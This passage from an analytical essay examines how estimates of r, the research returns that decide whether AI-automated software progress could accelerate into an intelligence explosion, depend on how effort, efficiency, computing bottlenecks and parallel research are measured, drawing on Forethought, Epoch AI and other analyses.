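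From these and other figures, Forethought estimated r at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stops growing. Allowing for fixed hardware therefore changed the estimate more than switching between jobs and degrees as the measure of effort did.

### Disagreement about efficiency moves r further

Analysts disagree even more about how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. They also cite an estimate of only 1.5-fold a year for small models. The commenter who used tenfold got estimates from 8-fold to 30-fold, depending on which models went into the calculation.

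The next table combines four of these rates with the two measures of effort at OpenAI.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r, counting staff | r, counting computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 3-fold | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 10-fold | 2.76 | 1.76 |
| 30-fold | 4.08 | 2.60 |

Measuring effort by computing instead of staff lowers r by 36%, while using tenfold instead of threefold annual growth in efficiency more than doubles it. The choice between staff and computing changes whether r is above or below 1 only if efficiency grows about threefold a year. With either measure, r is well above 1 at tenfold growth and well below 1 at 1.5-fold growth.

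The measures of effort and efficiency also have to cover the same work. The tenfold figure includes improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason. Dividing it by the growth in papers about pretraining would credit pretraining research with gains that came from other work.

Even within computer vision, the choice of efficiency measure can move r across the threshold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for efficiency with one of 16 months from OpenAI, which tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. With the same growth in the number of authors, the slower rate would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.8.

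### Weighting each input by what it costs

Analysts don't have to choose between counting people and counting chips. The spending-weighted measure of effort from Cunningham and colleagues covers researchers (L), computing for experiments (E) and inference computing (K), which runs AI models as research assistants:

growth of effort = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Each g is a logarithmic growth rate, and each S is that input's share of research spending. The shares are the right weights if the company spends its money well.

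1. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the company would move money from salaries to chips. It stops when both produce the same amount.
2. A 1% increase in an input then adds research in proportion to what the company spends on that input.
3. If doubling every input doubles research effort, the effects of a 1% increase in each input must add up to 1%. Each effect therefore equals the input's share of spending.

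A company that misjudges the value of chips will have the wrong shares, so the weights partly reflect what its managers believe.

In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experiment computing both triple each year. The unknown shares of these two inputs then make no difference, because any weighted average of two equal growth rates equals that same rate. Efficiency also triples, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

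An r of exactly 1 is partly the result of rounding. It is based on estimates that staff grows two- to threefold a year and chips 3.3-fold. With equal weight on each, r is 1.16 if staff doubles each year and 0.96 if it triples.

Counting inference computing as research effort could lower r further. Cunningham and colleagues left it out for lack of data, though they note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Suppose staff account for 40% of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, experiments account for 55% and grow 3.3-fold, and inference accounts for 5% and grows 100-fold. Then r is 0.88, compared with 1.02 if inference is left out. An analyst who counts only people and experiments could therefore overestimate r just as AI starts to do much of the research.

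Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether AI progress is already fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. At an r of 1, that requires each doubling of efficiency to at least double research effort. A doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. The index has risen about 16 points since the launch of coding agents, so the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported equals 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is too weak for now, though it is getting stronger.

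A different measure of efficiency can reverse this conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and each point would have to add only about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, each point would have to add more than 40%. The measure of staff has a smaller effect. If staff grew twofold a year instead of threefold, with staff and chips weighted equally, the requirement would fall only to about 13%.

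The 9% is itself a high estimate because it applies a self-reported gain in people's work to all research effort. If people's work had half the weight, the figure would be about 4%, which would be too low even with efficiency growing tenfold.

### From r to speed

The law of motion converts r into a speed. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β).

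1. When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β).
2. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.
3. Since β = λ/r, the factor is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). With λ at 1, it is 2^(1/r − 1).

In the earlier example, drift in lines per hour led to an estimate of 0.79 for r, when the true value was 1.58. With λ at 1, each doubling takes 0.77 times as long as the last if r is 1.58, and 1.20 times as long if r is 0.79. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take 3.2 months at the true value and 7.4 months at the estimated one. Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, take about 4 months at the true value and 26 months at the estimated one.

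In Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month, and the fifth takes 100 days if r is 0.7 and less than five days if r is 3.

The result also depends heavily on λ, which few analysts can measure. In its later forecast, Forethought replaces λ in the formula with 0.3, the product of 0.6, which accounts for people getting in each other's way, and 0.5, the weight given to thinking as opposed to computing. The table shows how long five doublings take if the first takes a month.

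| r | Months, exponent 1 | Months, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 10.3 |
| 0.825 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 1.44 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The slowest case takes 42 times as long as the fastest with an exponent of 1, but less than three times as long with an exponent of 0.3. If Forethought's exponent is right, a mistake in measuring effort has little effect on the first few doublings, and the difference takes longer to build up.

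### What Forethought's forecast assumes about r

Forethought's August 2025 forecast gives r a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from the number of authors in computer vision and adjusts the result five times.

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Growth in authors and efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
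| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Only the cut from 4 to 3 corrects the measure of effort. The other adjustments concern what counts as better software or how the future will differ from the past. Several are close to guesses, and Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

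An error in the original count still carries through every step. If the logarithm of true effort in computer vision grew 1.5 times as fast as the logarithm of the number of authors, the final r would be 0.8 instead of 1.2.

Forethought's forecast also assumes a starting speed: full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. It then estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Forethought attributes half of past AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress, or 24 doublings at the recent pace it assumes of one every three months.

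With the median starting speed, the formula gives about six months for 24 doublings if r is 1.2, and about 17 months if r is 0.8. Both times would be longer if the formula included the decline in r as software approaches its limits. So an error in counting authors could change whether three years of progress happen in one year, even though it would barely affect the time taken by the first five doublings.

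The r needed to fit three years of progress into one depends on the starting speed. On the same simplified calculation, r must be about 2.6 if automation initially doubles the speed, 0.9 if the initial increase is eightfold and 0.64 if it is 32-fold.

### What happens if computing stops growing?

Some researchers think the supply of chips matters more than how anyone measures effort. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model with computing, the condition for an explosion is no longer r > 1 but

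(1 − w) · r > 1

where w is the weight of computing in research. Their weight of two-thirds, based on OpenAI's spending, divides r by three, so their 0.96 for OpenAI becomes 0.32, and their estimates from papers fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

In this model, the choice between counting staff and counting all inputs no longer affects the answer. Staff alone gave an r of 1.29 in the same OpenAI data, but much of the progress came from growth in computing, and removing that part brings r back to 0.32. The uncertainty is now in w rather than in the measure of effort.

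The weight w could be much lower than two-thirds. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. That implies w is only 0.22, since 10^(−0.22) is 0.6. The OpenAI data would then give about 0.9 for the left side of the condition, just below the threshold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the left side would be about 1.9. The researchers were guessing about a situation few of them had faced, but OpenAI's spending share is also unreliable if the company misjudged how much computing it needed.

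Forethought's reduction for computing, from 4 to 3, seems small given that its simulation gives thinking and computing equal weight. If computing for vision research grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with the four- to fivefold growth in the computation used to train AI models, including it at half weight would lower the original r from about 1.45 to 0.86. Holding computing fixed would then halve r to 0.43. Forethought replies that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers may not have been able to do more of these experiments over time. It also thinks that work after pretraining depends less on experiments.

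In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether research labor can replace computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, should be high.

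Two measures of research computing gave opposite estimates of σ, which describes how easily thinking can replace chips. Treating all research computing alike gave 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace chips. Measuring computing by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the largest models gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more thinking is useless without more experiments.

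| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − w) · r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

When σ is below 1, computing eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A better count of research hours would not change the forecast.

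But the evidence for a σ near zero is weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. They also inferred many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This is true of experiments of a given size, such as training a model as good as GPT-3. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, better software also makes the largest models more capable, so the number of experiments at the largest scale doesn't rise. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need experiments near that scale.

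AI researchers may not always need large experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Whitfill and Wu accept that small experiments can stand in for large ones, but the conditions for an intelligence explosion change only if small experiments become better substitutes than before. That would require AI researchers to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from them. Forethought thinks researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, choose more promising experiments and stop runs early.

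A fixed supply of chips could also limit the value of good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training computing to use it. Efficiency and effort could then both look healthy while computing was growing, but progress would stop some time after computing stopped growing. They also mention a milder possibility, that researchers have favoured methods for large models because they expected to have more chips each year, and might look for different methods if the supply were fixed.

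The time needed to train each new model is another constraint, which Forethought expects to delay an explosion more than prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could cut each run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computation.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

The law of motion puts no upper limit on how much work people can do in parallel. If λ is above zero, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible because even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

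The economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of organizing research could delay an intelligence explosion even after AI can do all the research. Progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, according to the summary in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. Trammell considers this ability a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion.

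Historical data provide little evidence about λ. Erdil and colleagues estimate it at 0.39 for chess, so doubling the number of tests makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. For computer vision, their central estimate is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way. Neither field ever had a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers.

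AI could avoid part of the problem by thinking faster. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the amount of thinking by 900. In its simple economic model, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, or about 15 times in total. Progress would be about 8 times as fast if the whole 900-fold increase came from extra copies, and 30 times as fast if it all came from speed.

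Total researcher-hours are the same in all three cases, because a thousand people working for an hour count the same as one person working for a thousand hours.
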